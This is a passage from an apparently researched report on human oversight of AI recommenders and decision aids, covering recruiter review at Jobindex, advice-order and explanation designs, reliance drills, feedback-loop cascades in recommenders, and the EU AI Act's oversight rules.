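| – their picks from later searches | 0.876 |

Recruiters contacted a more balanced group of candidates (a ratio of 0.791) than the top ranks of the lists offered (0.710). This is the best evidence for human review because both figures describe the same jobs and lists. The balance also improved as recruiters looked more closely, from 0.650 among the listed candidates they saw to 0.743 among those whose profiles they opened and 0.791 among those they contacted.

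Kaya and Bogers also conclude that checking the list and then searching is fairer than searching alone. This is much less certain, because recruiters chose which jobs to check, often by how hard the job seemed and which industry it was in. The system produced lists for all jobs, whether or not recruiters checked them, so those lists show roughly how much that choice mattered. Its top candidates scored 0.710 for checked jobs and 0.699 for all jobs, which implies about 0.68 for skipped ones. The two kinds of job therefore differed by about 0.03 before any recruiter acted, while the recruiters' results differed by only 0.041. (The paper's text gives 0.063, which doesn't match its averages.) For the full lists of 100, the difference before recruiters acted was about 0.05. These are rough estimates, but the choice of jobs could explain most or all of the apparent benefit of checking the list first.

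The ratio also compares all the women in the database with all the men, whatever their qualifications. If many of the jobs were for electricians, it would fall below 1 even if recruiters treated male and female electricians alike. Kaya and Bogers partly addressed this by comparing candidates within each of 87 job categories. Recruiters favoured women in 13 categories and men in the rest. The ratio was 0.73 in childcare, where women had 64% of the CVs, and 1.39 in executive management, where men had 75%. Differences between industries therefore do not fully explain the imbalance, but these figures do not separate checked jobs from skipped ones.

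A balanced list may still contain poor matches, and Jobindex does not know who got the jobs. It knows only that 15% of the people contacted replied positively, 14% replied negatively and the rest did not answer. More balanced lists received very slightly more positive replies, with a correlation of 0.067. This is some evidence that balance did not reduce candidates' interest, but it does not show whether they were able to do the jobs.

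Candidates had stated their gender on about 41% of CVs, and the researchers inferred it from first names for another 36%. The trends were the same when they used only the stated genders. Of the two authors, only Kaya, who works for Jobindex, had access to the data.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

Jobindex shows its recruiters the recommender's list before they search. Many researchers recommend the opposite order, so that reviewers form their own view before a recommendation can influence it. *First Impressions* (2026) found that AI summaries of product reviews swayed shoppers most when they came before the reviews.

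*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) was an early test of designs meant to make people think before seeing an AI's suggestion. It asked 199 people to look at photographs of meals, then find and replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI recognised that ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others used one of three designs: they decided before seeing the suggestion, waited 30 seconds for it, or had to click to see it.

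When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion straight away followed it 64% of the time, compared with 48% under the three designs. In these cases, they found the right ingredient 8% of the time, compared with 27% under the designs and 49% for people with no AI. Across all meals, however, the designs made almost no difference (57% right, compared with 56%). People using the designs seem to have lost about as much by rejecting good suggestions as they gained by rejecting bad ones. The three designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the result is not specific to deciding first.

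According to the online training module *Judge first, then ask*, Agudo and colleagues later tested the effect of deciding before consulting the AI, by itself, with 150 people. Those who decided first were nearly twice as likely to be right when the AI was wrong, but did worse when it was right. Deciding first is therefore worthwhile only if the system makes many mistakes.

Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) found no overall gain from changing how people received advice from a very accurate AI. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, they asked 86 people whether two photographs showed the same man. The AI was right 92.5% of the time. In one condition, people decided first and saw the AI's answer only if it differed from theirs. Their final answers were right 93.2% of the time, which was not significantly better than when people saw the advice at once. When the AI was wrong, they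 did significantly worse. In about a quarter of those cases they had made the same mistake as the AI, so nothing prompted them to look again. In two other experiments, with 80 and 77 people, letting participants ask for advice or for a similarity score did not improve overall performance either.

Other results are mixed too. In a study of 373 people cited in *AI Watchdog* (2026), three designs of this kind failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on judgments of psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Confidence may partly explain why first decisions are hard to shift. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people who were more confident in their first answer were less likely to switch to a different answer from the AI, even after the researchers controlled for which answer was correct. That analysis covered only 27 people.

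A stricter arrangement never shows the reviewer the advice. The person and the system answer separately, and a second person decides if they disagree. Berger (2026), in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, shows that this can match or beat a majority vote of three people with less human work. If the system is right with probability $p$, each person is right with probability $h$, and their mistakes are independent, the final accuracy is

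$$ph + h\,[p(1-h) + (1-p)h]$$

If the system and the people are each right 80% of the time, the final decision is right 89.6% of the time, the same as a majority vote of three people, and the second person judges only 32% of cases. But if the system is right 95% of the time and the people are still right 80% of the time, the final decision is right 94.4% of the time, slightly worse than the system alone. The arrangement works best when the people and the system are about equally accurate and make different mistakes.

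*Beyond AI advice* (2026) compared this arrangement with ordinary AI advice in ten existing data sets, covering more than 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people. *Judge first, then ask* reports an average gain of 4.45 percentage points. Some of the gain may come from the extra person rather than the order. Needing that person is also the main drawback, because disagreements arose in a fifth to almost half of cases. When the AI was wrong, the arrangement did worse than ordinary advice.

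A recruiter can't read 180,000 CVs before opening the software's list of 100, but she could run one search of her own first and then see whom the software had added. Jobindex could easily test this by randomly choosing, for each job, whether the recruiter's search or the software's list comes first. This would also prevent recruiters' preferences about which jobs to check from skewing the results.

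### Explanations that make checking cheap

Operators often add explanations in the hope that reviewers will spot bad reasoning. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations led people to follow the AI more, largely on wrong predictions, and did not improve accuracy. Expertise helps only somewhat. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) tested tutors and members of the public on teaching decisions. When the AI gave a wrong answer without an explanation, tutors also got the question wrong 66% of the time and the public 76%. Wrong suggestions also misled people when they came with written reasoning or highlighted text.

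An AI's explanation can be false. In *Human-AI Collaborative Game Testing with Vision Language Models* (2025), testers looked for faults in video games. On cases that the AI misjudged, they were right 32.2% of the time without the AI's help and 20.3% with it. Adding reference material about the game raised the accuracy of testers with AI help to 27.4%. When the AI also misdescribed the scene, testers with its help were right only 9.8% of the time.

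Explanations worked much better in a study of default judgments, which courts give against people who do not respond to a lawsuit. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) describes an assistant that helped reviewers check the paperwork in debt cases and cited the documents behind its answers. Reviewers who used it made 62% fewer errors when checking the balance of the debt, and 47% and 48% fewer on two other checks. Each check took 24% to 34% less time, although the reduction was not statistically significant for two of them.

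The difference is probably due to how much work it takes to check the explanation. *AI Watchdog* cites five experiments with 731 people in which explanations reduced overreliance only if checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. A reviewer can look up a cited balance in seconds. A recruiter who reads that an applicant scores 8 out of 10 for leadership would have to study the whole CV to dispute it, so she will probably accept the score. A link to the line in the CV that produced the score would help her more than a paragraph of reasoning.

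Another approach is to replace the recommendation with evidence for and against each option. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) tested this "evaluative" support with people reporting illegal posts, who had to pick the law that a post broke. When the AI was wrong, they picked the right law substantially more often than people who got a recommendation with a conventional explanation. But the reviewer has to read and weigh the evidence for every post, which may be too slow for a moderator with a long queue.

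### Position on the list and ease of reading

A ranked list influences reviewers even if it comes with no advice. In *Does fair ranking lead to fair recruitment outcomes?*, Fabris, Rus and colleagues (2025) had 142 crowd workers in Europe shortlist one or three candidates for each of ten jobs from lists of 10 or 20 invented people. Half the people on each list had European names and half had non-European names, and the researchers designed the two groups to be equally qualified.

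Participants made 31% of their choices from the bottom half of the list when the candidates were similar, and 18% when they differed a lot. If position made no difference and the candidates were equally good, the figure would be 50%. The 18% partly reflects candidate quality, because the rankings tended to put better candidates higher. The bottom half received 27% of choices when the page showed full profiles, compared with 22% when participants had to click to see the details. Telling participants that an AI had selected the candidates made no significant difference.

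The researchers then changed the order to favour one group or the other. The table shows how much less likely non-European candidates were to be shortlisted than Europeans, on average. The last two columns split the tasks by whether people chose mostly from the top of the list or looked further down.

| Order of the list | All tasks | Mostly chose from the top | Looked further down |
|---|---|---|---|
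| Mostly Europeans first | 22% | 41% | 4% |
| By suitability | 12% | 19% | – |
| Mostly non-Europeans first | 1% | 2% | 0% |

Listing non-European candidates first only brought them level with the Europeans, whereas listing Europeans first gave the Europeans a large advantage. An operator who measured only the order of the list would therefore misjudge the result. These rankings were extreme, and most of the participants were probably not recruiters. In follow-up interviews, though, most of the 12 experienced recruiters also worked from the top down. Several wrongly assumed that the software had sorted the list by years of experience or number of matching skills, which could lead them to stop reading too early.

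The finding about full profiles is compatible with designs that slow people down, because Buçinca and colleagues made the AI's suggestion harder to reach, whereas Fabris and colleagues made the facts about candidates harder to reach. A sensible screen would make only the suggestion harder to reach. Fabris and colleagues recommend showing full profiles by default but delaying names and other demographic clues. Fuller profiles take longer to scroll through, which is a real drawback on a list of 100.

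### Time and feedback

The Jobindex results suggest that human review improves with attention, which takes time. The company tells recruiters to spend less time on each job in busy periods, and Kaya and Bogers think this may explain why the gender ratio varied so much from month to month. They did not compare the ratio with the time recruiters spent, so this is a plausible guess. Spending more time on each case also means handling fewer cases, 20% fewer if a recruiter spends five minutes on each instead of four.

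More time does not help if reviewers spend it badly. In the study of persuasive explanations, the most persuasive ones made people much slower but no more accurate. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave people 20 minutes to check an AI's grades on 82 exam answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this frustrating and ineffective. They felt better about approaches such as focusing on borderline cases. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, warn that productivity targets can reward reviewers for accepting outputs quickly. Improving the review screen may help little where employers set such targets.

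Feedback on past decisions may help reviewers who trust a system too much or too little, but it can also make them rely on it too heavily. Kokje and colleagues describe an earlier face-matching experiment in which people learned after each decision whether they had been right. As they repeatedly saw the AI give correct advice, they relied on it more, which can lead to automation bias. Feedback should be more useful if it includes the rare cases in which the reviewer accepted the system's mistake, since she would otherwise never hear about them.

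Recruiters get little feedback of this kind. At Jobindex, they can see how many candidates replied positively, but they rarely learn who got the job. An employer could tell them, but this might happen months later and would cover only the candidates the recruiters had put forward.

### Redesigning the reviewer's job

*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* reports on eight university tutors who spent three months overseeing an AI assistant that helped 159 statistics students. Each tutor read at least five conversations a week and commented on the AI's behaviour. They found the work repetitive, felt cut off from the students and could not tell whether their comments changed anything.

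The researchers made six changes to the screen tutors used to review conversations. A filter let tutors choose which conversations to review, which made the work more interesting, and a sharing feature gave them a sense of working with colleagues. Neither change convinced the tutors that their work mattered, because the lecturer used their comments to update the assistant only once. An operator can fix that problem only by acting on what reviewers report and telling them it has done so.

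Faas and colleagues reached similar conclusions in their 2025 workshops. The participants, four groups of three people from computer science and psychology, wanted a clear role, insight into how the AI worked, a meaningful contribution and contact with other reviewers. Both studies are good evidence about what makes this work tolerable, but neither shows that improving the job leads reviewers to catch more errors. Testing that would require a larger trial that counted the errors.

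Operators can also change when people step in. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026), a field experiment in customer service at Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, found that human help worked better when software requested it because of a technical problem, or when people decided to step in themselves. It worked much less well when the software requested help because a customer had become upset, since the harm had already happened. Responsibility also has to be clear. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to a hiring case with two official overseers, they saw a risk that each would leave problems to the other.

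### Measuring a reviewer

To tell whether any of these changes has improved review, an operator has to measure what share of the system's mistakes reviewers catch and what share of its correct answers they reject. How often reviewers agree with the system is a poor guide, as *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) also points out.

*Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving reviewers deliberately wrong advice to see whether they notice. A moderator could be shown a harmless post with a false warning. A recruiter could be given a ranking with an excellent invented applicant in 90th place, to test whether she looks beyond the applicants it recommends. The operator also needs to include cases where it knows the system is right, because otherwise a reviewer could pass by rejecting all the system's advice.

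One test in every 50 cases adds about 2% to the workload, but a precise result takes many tests. If a reviewer catches 30 of 50 planted errors, her true rate could be anywhere from 46% to 74%. Narrowing that range to five percentage points either side would take about 370 tests. Someone must also make sure that no planted error affects a real person. Reviewers who expect tests may also be more alert than usual, so the result would overstate how many errors they normally catch. Hunter and colleagues argue for the method but did not test it. A trial registered in 2026, *An Experimental Study of AI Decision Support and Human Judgment*, uses a similar method to see whether two rounds of helpful advice make people more likely to follow misleading advice in a third.

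Activity logs might be a cheaper way to spot reviewers who may be missing errors. *Judge first, then ask* describes a study of 77 people working with an assistant that made planted errors. Those who missed the errors pasted the assistant's text five or six times a minute, usually in whole paragraphs, while those who caught them pasted one to three times a minute and often edited the text. Three short tasks are too little evidence for judging an employee, but logs could help an operator decide where to run tests.

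Reviewers can override a system at very different rates and still improve its decisions by the same amount. Suppose one recruiter overrides the system 40 times in 1,000 cases, improving 25 decisions and spoiling 15, while another overrides it 12 times, improving 11 and spoiling one. The first looks far more active, but both have a net gain of ten correct decisions. To measure this, an independent expert has to judge a sample of the overrides without knowing which answer came from the system. The expert should also judge a sample of accepted recommendations to find errors the recruiters missed.

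An operator learns more about how reviewers rely on a system if they record their own answer before seeing its recommendation. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) describes four outcomes for cases where the two answers differ and one is right. The reviewer may rightly keep her answer, wrongly give it up, rightly adopt the system's, or wrongly reject it. An operator can't learn about reliance from cases where both gave the same answer at first. Recording first answers takes extra time and changes how people work, so an operator might do it for only a sample of cases. In hiring, the records will still be incomplete because an employer never learns how well a rejected applicant would have done the job.

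Any operator can compare outcomes with and without the reviewer by saving each recommendation before review, which takes little effort. Kaya and Bogers could compare recruiters with the software because Jobindex had kept the system's original list. Such a comparison shows what the reviewer changed, but judging whether the changes were improvements requires a way to tell which outcome was better. Job suitability is harder to judge than gender balance, which can be counted.

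An operator can measure what review adds by sending a random selection of cases to a reviewer and letting the rest go through without one. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) suggests controlled experiments that compare different oversight designs, which would avoid leaving anyone without a reviewer. The main drawback is that such experiments must be large. Reliably detecting an improvement in accuracy from 90% to 92% takes about 3,200 cases in each group. Jobindex would need about three months to handle enough jobs for both groups, but a small employer might need years and would do better to pool its results with others that use the same software.

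## How small human errors grow through the feedback loop

Planted errors can show how often a reviewer misses a mistake, but not what happens afterwards. A recruiter's mistake may affect only one vacancy, but a mistake by someone who rates or labels data can change what a recommender system learns, then what it shows people, and then the data it learns from next. Kennedy and colleagues argue that human oversight therefore carries its own risk of cascade failure, in which several seemingly trivial failures build up into a large one.

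### From one wrong rating to a cascade

Kennedy and colleagues focus mainly on people upstream who judge the data a recommender uses or the results it retrieves. They expect this work to be especially hard for conversational recommenders, because the meaning of a request depends so much on its context.

1. A rater reads a viewer's request for "something light". She assumes this means a comedy and marks a gentle drama as a poor answer.
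2. The system learns from her rating and connects the word "light" with gentle dramas a little less strongly.
3. Its recommendations get slightly worse, although each one still looks reasonable.
4. Viewers can't choose dramas they are not offered, so the next round of data contains less evidence that anyone wanted them.
5. Nobody steps in, because no single change is big enough to look like a fault, and the cycle repeats.

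Kennedy and colleagues add that a long run of poor recommendations may speed up the process. In the worst case, they expect model collapse, the decline that can occur when models train on the output of earlier models. Collapse is unlikely for most recommenders because they learn largely from what people do, and a viewer given a poor list can still skip everything on it.

### Where the idea comes from

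The idea of a cascade comes from *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work* (Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues, 2021), a study of "data cascades" by Google researchers. Between May and July 2020, they interviewed 53 people who built AI systems for purposes such as detecting cancer, assessing loans and preventing poaching. Of these, 23 were based in India or worked mainly on projects there, 16 in the United States, and 14 in East and West Africa.

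The researchers defined data cascades as compounding events in which problems with data cause harm later on. Among the interviewees, 92% had experienced at least one cascade, and 45.3% had experienced two or more in a single project. The researchers grouped the causes into four types.

| Cause | Share of interviewees | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Messy physical conditions | 54.7% | A traffic camera moved slightly in bad weather, and the system failed to detect violations |
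| Too little knowledge of the subject | 43.4% | The data for a system that predicted poaching left out most of the attacks |
| Conflicting rewards | 32.1% | Field workers forgot to reset a GPS app, which recorded every hour instead of every five minutes |
| Poor documentation between organisations | 20.8% | Collaborators changed the structure of a robotics data set, and the team lost four months of data |

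These figures come from interviewees' accounts of their own work. The researchers recruited many of them through professional networks and personal contacts, so the 92% is not an estimate for AI projects in general.

The study by Sambasivan and colleagues also covered high-stakes AI in general, not recommenders. Kennedy and colleagues cite it when they call data cascades one of the best-known failures of recommender systems, but it does not show this. They also list insufficient oversight as a main cause of cascades, but it is not among the four causes in the table. Sambasivan and colleagues do suggest that similar problems may exist throughout AI development, in milder or more severe forms.

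Two of their findings are still relevant to recommenders. Some cascades took two or three years to appear, and some began with human judgments that the developers had treated as correct. One interviewee in India said that 10–15% of the past insurance decisions his system learned from were inaccurate. In most of the examples, however, the damage only passed from the data to the finished system, whereas in a recommender it can also pass back into the data.

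### A toy model

A toy model can show when this return journey makes an error grow. Suppose two equally good songs compete for the same place in a feed. Because of one rating error, the first song starts with a 0.52 share of the exposure and the second with 0.48. If the first song's share is $s$ in one round, its share in the next is

$$\frac{s^2}{s^2 + (1-s)^2}$$

The first song's share rises to about 0.54, 0.58, 0.65, 0.78 and 0.93 over five rounds. If each song's next share is instead proportional to its current one, the first song's share stays at 0.52 and the error does not grow.

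Replacing the 2 in the formula with a number $\alpha$ covers both cases. The error grows if $\alpha$ is above 1, stays the same if it is exactly 1, and shrinks if it is below 1. A cascade therefore requires a small lead in exposure to produce a more than proportional lead in the next round. This could happen if the system always puts the leading song first and people mostly play whatever comes first.

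Germano and Sobbrio (2018), in *Opinion Dynamics via Search Engines (and other Algorithmic Gatekeepers)*, find a similar condition in a model of a search engine that ranks websites partly by popularity. An initial gap in ranking grows if users favour higher-ranked sites strongly enough. They also find that a claim can attract more total traffic when fewer websites make it, because clicks concentrate on those few sites, which then rise in the ranking and attract more. This may help some false claims spread.

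The toy model's result depends heavily on the assumption that both songs are equally good. If people chose the second song 10% more often when offered both equally, it would overtake the first despite the error. But the longer the error lasts, the better the second song has to be. After three rounds, it would need to be about 1.9 times as appealing. Small errors are therefore most likely to determine which item wins when the items are similarly appealing. Listeners lose little when the wrong song wins in such cases, but the musician who made the other song may lose most of her audience.

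Correcting the rating late does not correct the behaviour data that the error has already produced. If someone finds the error after three rounds and removes the two points it originally added, the first song still has a share of 0.63 and reaches about 0.9 two rounds later. A reviewer would also have to know which data to discount, and by then the first song's many plays make its success look deserved.

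### Growth and fading in real feeds

The best recent field evidence comes from a Chinese short-video platform with more than 400 million daily users. In spring 2022, it ran a campaign for about a week to get people to sleep earlier, with short videos of celebrities telling viewers to go to bed. For a random 10% of users, the platform raised these videos' scores between 1 and 5 a.m. until one had appeared in the user's feed. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*.

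The campaign backfired, and use of the app between 1 and 5 a.m. rose by 13.8% in the campaign week and was still 3.6% higher eight weeks later. Over those eight weeks, the platform also gave a larger share of the feed to videos about games, anime and sports, which tended to appeal to the same people as celebrity videos, and a smaller share to videos about books and cars. Luo and colleagues conclude that the system had been showing some people too few celebrity videos and learned this from their response to the campaign.

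The experiment shows that one human decision, affecting at most one boosted video per person, can change feeds for weeks. It is weaker evidence for a cascade. The platform made the decision deliberately, and according to the researchers, the decision corrected the system's estimate of what people liked. The effect on night-time use also shrank by about three quarters, whereas in a cascade it would have grown. The researchers inferred the system's role from changes in the feeds, so some of the effect may have come from viewers getting used to staying up late.

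An older experiment tested something closer to a random human error. Muchnik and colleagues gave some comments on a Reddit-like site a false first vote, up or down, and left others alone. The experiment covered more than 100,000 comments, according to *A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media*. Comments with a false upvote were more likely to receive further upvotes. Those with a false downvote attracted more downvotes, but also enough upvotes to cancel them out. If raters' mistakes work the same way, rating an item too highly is more dangerous than rating it too low, because other people are less likely to correct the mistake. However, this experiment tested how people influence one another, not how a recommender retrains.

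### Popularity in simulations and in a newsroom

Researchers have studied the long-run effects of retraining mostly in simulations, usually measuring popularity bias, the problem Popcorn was built to reduce. In *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) started with purchases by 1,021 Amazon customers and listening records from 366 users of the music site Last.fm. They then simulated two years of choices under each of eight recommenders, retrained monthly. The simulated users took some items from the recommendations and chose others themselves.

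The researchers measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every item sells equally and close to 1 if a few items make up nearly all the sales. For one recommender, SpectralCF, the coefficient on the Amazon data was 0.71 when customers ignored the recommendations and 0.95 when they always followed them. When the share of choices that followed SpectralCF rose from 20% to 80%, purchases of coffee rose by 36% and purchases of electrical outlets fell by 86%. ItemKNN, an older method that recommends items similar to past choices, moved some sales to niche products instead. Concentration changed much less on the music data. On both data sets, concentration grew more slowly over time and seemed to approach a limit.

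*A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025) also found that purchases became concentrated on fewer items under most recommenders. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026), an overview of the field, argues that problems such as unequal exposure come from the structure of ranking and feedback rather than from the type of model. The large difference between SpectralCF and ItemKNN suggests that the model matters too.

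Simulation results also depend heavily on how the simulated people behave. Barlacchi and colleagues found that each person's choices became less varied over time however often they followed the recommendations, even if they never did. The simulated users already favoured popular items and things they had bought before, so the recommender cannot explain all of the narrowing.

In a live test at a news publisher, reported in *Controlled Personalization in Legacy Media Online Services* (2025), readers who received personalised recommendations saw less popularity bias than readers who did not. The publisher's existing system gave a lot of weight to an article's popularity, so personalisation weakened a rich-get-richer loop. Whether a recommender increases concentration depends partly on the system it replaces.

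Not every increase in concentration is a failure. *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Stoecker, Bayer and Weber, 2025) points out that a feedback loop can also bring a good item to many more people. It is hard to tell whether an item became popular because of its quality or because of the system. *How algorithmic popularity bias hinders or promotes quality* explains that popularity rankings rely on good items gaining an early lead. A rating error can give that lead to a worse item.

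### Why ordinary tests miss slow damage

Live tests on a small share of users, like those Google runs before a launch, are good at finding immediate effects but can miss effects that build up through the feedback loop, according to Zheng and Zhao (2025, *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments*). If 1% of users see a new version, the other 99% still produce most of the data that both versions learn from. Creators also have little reason to adapt to a version so few people see.

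Zheng and Zhao, who work for the gaming platform Roblox, describe a new thumbnail format that a platform launched in two phases. Tests before each launch found no significant effect, but later analyses found an improvement. They give few details, and all their examples are of benefits that the tests underestimated. But tests could underestimate harm for the same reason, so an operator could launch a change with a slow-growing fault after a test that found no problem.

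An ordinary test measures only the difference between the two versions, so it is even less likely to reveal a rating error that both have already learned. Zheng and Zhao suggest either training each version only on data from its own users, which is resource-intensive, or expanding the test in steps until each version serves half the users. The first method would catch slow damage from a new set of ratings if only one version used them.

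### Exploration, debiasing and fresh ratings

One remedy is exploration, which means deliberately showing some items the system knows little about. In *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested this on one of the largest short-video platforms by reserving some places in the feed for new and little-watched videos. Once a video had received a set number of positive responses, it was no longer eligible for these places and competed like any other.

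They divided the videos as well as the users between the two versions, so that 5% of users, for example, saw only 5% of the videos. Otherwise, videos that exploration had made popular would also have appeared in the ordinary feed and hidden the difference. Over three months, 48% more videos received at least 10,000 positive responses with exploration, and 54% more reached 10 million. Evidently, many good videos had not been shown to enough users early on.

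A drawback of exploration is that people see more videos they may not like. Su and colleagues say that standard tests often show no gain in engagement or even a loss, so an operator that judges exploration by its immediate results may abandon it.

Debiasing instead corrects the data or the model. In the toy model, suppose the first song is shown 7,800 times and the second 2,200 times, and listeners play each song one time in ten. The first song gets 780 plays and the second 220, but the songs are equally appealing because both are played in 10% of their showings. An operator that ranked songs by this rate would remove the advantage the error created. Real corrections are harder because people also respond to an item's position and existing popularity.

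Few researchers have checked whether such corrections last. Stoecker and colleagues screened 347 papers and found only 24 that tested a remedy through repeated retraining or on live users. More than half of the 24 measured only performance, such as clicks, not fairness. They also cite simulations in which remedies that worked at first failed later.

Debiasing also can't recover information about items that nobody saw. In *We're Still Doing It (All) Wrong*, Said, Pera and Ekstrand (2025) criticise treating records of behaviour as the truth about what people want. They consider collecting judgments from users or experts specifically for evaluation promising, but say that few researchers do this and that it would be hard to do on a large scale. YouTube's star ratings are only a partial example, because viewers rate videos they have already watched.

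Fresh ratings would help most if operators chose some items at random and gave them to raters who could not see the earlier scores or view counts. A second rater might then notice that the gentle drama was a good answer after all. Human judgment can start a cascade, but it can also stop one if it doesn't depend on what the system has already promoted.

### Schools, social media and online shops

Kennedy and colleagues apply their argument to three settings. In education, software recommends exercises and lessons to each pupil, and a poor choice can affect what the pupil learns and how far she advances. Teachers can rarely watch the recommendations as the software makes them. They usually see a dashboard, summary report or test results afterwards.

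A loop could easily form here if the software underestimates a pupil and gives her only easy exercises, because her correct answers may give little evidence of whether she could do harder ones. However, the critics whom Kennedy and colleagues cite say that much "personalised" software follows a fixed program. Such software could keep one pupil at the wrong level, but it would not learn from her results, so it would not pass the error on to others. Teachers also have an advantage over most reviewers because they know the pupil outside the software. A short test with harder questions would provide the data that the system lacks.

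Kennedy and colleagues describe social media recommendations that spread conspiracy theories and hateful posts, and automated moderation that makes many mistakes because too few people oversee it. Their main example is Meta's uneven moderation of Arabic and Hebrew. The gap could widen if moderators' decisions on flagged posts became training data, since software that flags more posts in one language also collects more examples of it. The study they cite found a difference but did not test whether it was growing.

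Recommenders in online shops tend to favour products that already sell well, which makes it harder for small sellers to reach customers. Critics also accuse several large shops of promoting their own goods, or goods that earn them more, over better matches for the customer's search. An employee who notices this has to choose between the firm's interest and the customer's. Kennedy and colleagues say that people are as likely to choose one as the other, but this claim rests on the European Commission experiment behind their disputed "half the time" figure.

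The conflict of interest in online shops may be the most dangerous of the three cases, even though it is not really an error. When raters disagree at random, many of their mistakes cancel out. But staff who share an employer have a reason to lean the same way, so adding more of them won't cancel the bias. If every reviewer slightly favours the firm's own products, those products gain an advantage even without a feedback loop, and a loop may then increase it.

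### How to test the argument

Kennedy and colleagues' short position paper does not measure any cascade caused by human error, and none of its three examples follows a reviewer's error through several rounds of retraining. Its argument is plausible, because raters make mistakes, some recommenders learn from their ratings, and small changes can affect later recommendations. But evidence that the errors grow is missing. In the Chinese experiment the effect faded, and in the simulations concentration varied with the recommender and levelled off.

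To test for a cascade directly, a music service could deliberately add small errors by slightly raising the ratings of a random half of several thousand new songs. After each retraining, researchers would compare the exposure of the songs with raised ratings to that of the others. Random selection would make the two groups about equally good, so a lasting difference in exposure would come from the false ratings. If the difference grew from round to round, $\alpha$ would be above 1 and the service would have a cascade. If it shrank, the system would be correcting the error by itself.

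The service could run a second version, with its own users, songs and training data, in which independent raters rescored a random sample of songs after each round. This would show whether human review stops the errors from growing, and how much review the service needs. Researchers should also record whether the staff who monitor the service notice anything wrong, since the argument depends on nobody noticing. In a third version, all the false ratings could go to songs from one record label, to test whether errors that favour one company do more damage than scattered ones.

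Some musicians would lose listeners in such an experiment, so the errors would have to be small and the service would have to compensate for the lost exposure afterwards. Researchers could first run a simulation by adding false ratings to a copy of the code that Barlacchi and colleagues have published. This would show which recommenders are most likely to magnify the false ratings.

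## What the law requires of human reviewers

The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) requires human oversight only for high-risk systems, and whether a recommender counts as high-risk depends mainly on what it is for. Employers will have to assign someone to oversee software that ranks job applicants, but a music service does not need anyone to check its recommendations.

### Which recommenders need an overseer

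Annex III of the Act covers high-risk uses in eight areas. The law firm Cuatrecasas's full list of these areas includes employment and education but not social media.

In May 2023, members of the European Parliament voted to add the recommender systems of social media platforms with more than 45 million users to the list of high-risk uses, according to Parliament's press release *AI Act*. Parliament's June 2023 position also included these systems, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2023) reported, but the final Act of 2024 does not. A feed could still be high-risk if its operator intended it to influence an election, since that use is on the list, but not if it does so unintentionally.

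The Act covers hiring software broadly. The European Commission's page of examples, *Employment*, includes tools that rank applicants and tools that search CV databases for candidates, so the recommender at Jobindex is almost certainly covered. Software that only schedules interviews or sorts CVs into a searchable database is exempt. The examples accompany draft guidelines that the Commission published in May 2026. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

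Systems that choose which social media users see a job advert are also high-risk, because they affect who learns about a vacancy. A platform could therefore need a human overseer for the job adverts in a feed but not for the other posts. This gives some protection to the woman who never sees an engineering job, provided the overseer compares who was shown the advert across many feeds. But a tool that only a jobseeker uses to rank vacancies is not on the list, so nobody would have a duty to notice if it hid the same job from the same woman.

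Employers can't avoid the rules by leaving the final decision to a recruiter. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, human involvement doesn't affect whether a system is high-risk, because it doesn't change the system's purpose. One of the Commission's examples is a background check that gives each applicant a risk score. A person formally reviews the files, but employers may drop high-scoring applicants before anyone opens their files.

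### What the overseer must be able to do

The company that develops the system, called the provider, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that overseers be able to understand what the system can and can't do, watch for faults, interpret and override its output, stop the system, and "remain aware" of automation bias. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer, usually the employer, to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

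These provisions cover much of what Sterz and colleagues call causal power and epistemic access, but they do less about motive. A recruiter whose manager rewards her for filling jobs quickly could have every ability on the list and still accept whatever the software suggests. "Support" might include enough time to read each CV, but the Act sets no minimum time.

Awareness is also a weak remedy for automation bias. In the European Commission's hiring and lending experiment, staff given a plain warning about discrimination still followed the generic AI at least as much as the fair one. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act concentrates on providers and so neglects other causes of the bias, such as people's work setting. Article 14 does not mention the opposite error, algorithm aversion.

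The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits. In most cases, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Employers that use software to rank applicants don't need a second reviewer.

An employer may find it easier to appoint an overseer than to prove that the oversight works. Companies often point to an organisational chart as sufficient evidence of oversight, according to the privacy professionals' association IAPP, but a chart can't show whether the people with authority have ever used it.

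The high-risk rules for hiring do not yet bind employers. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law published that July, described in Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), delayed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act*, a timeline updated in October 2026. Rules for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, follow on 2 August 2028.

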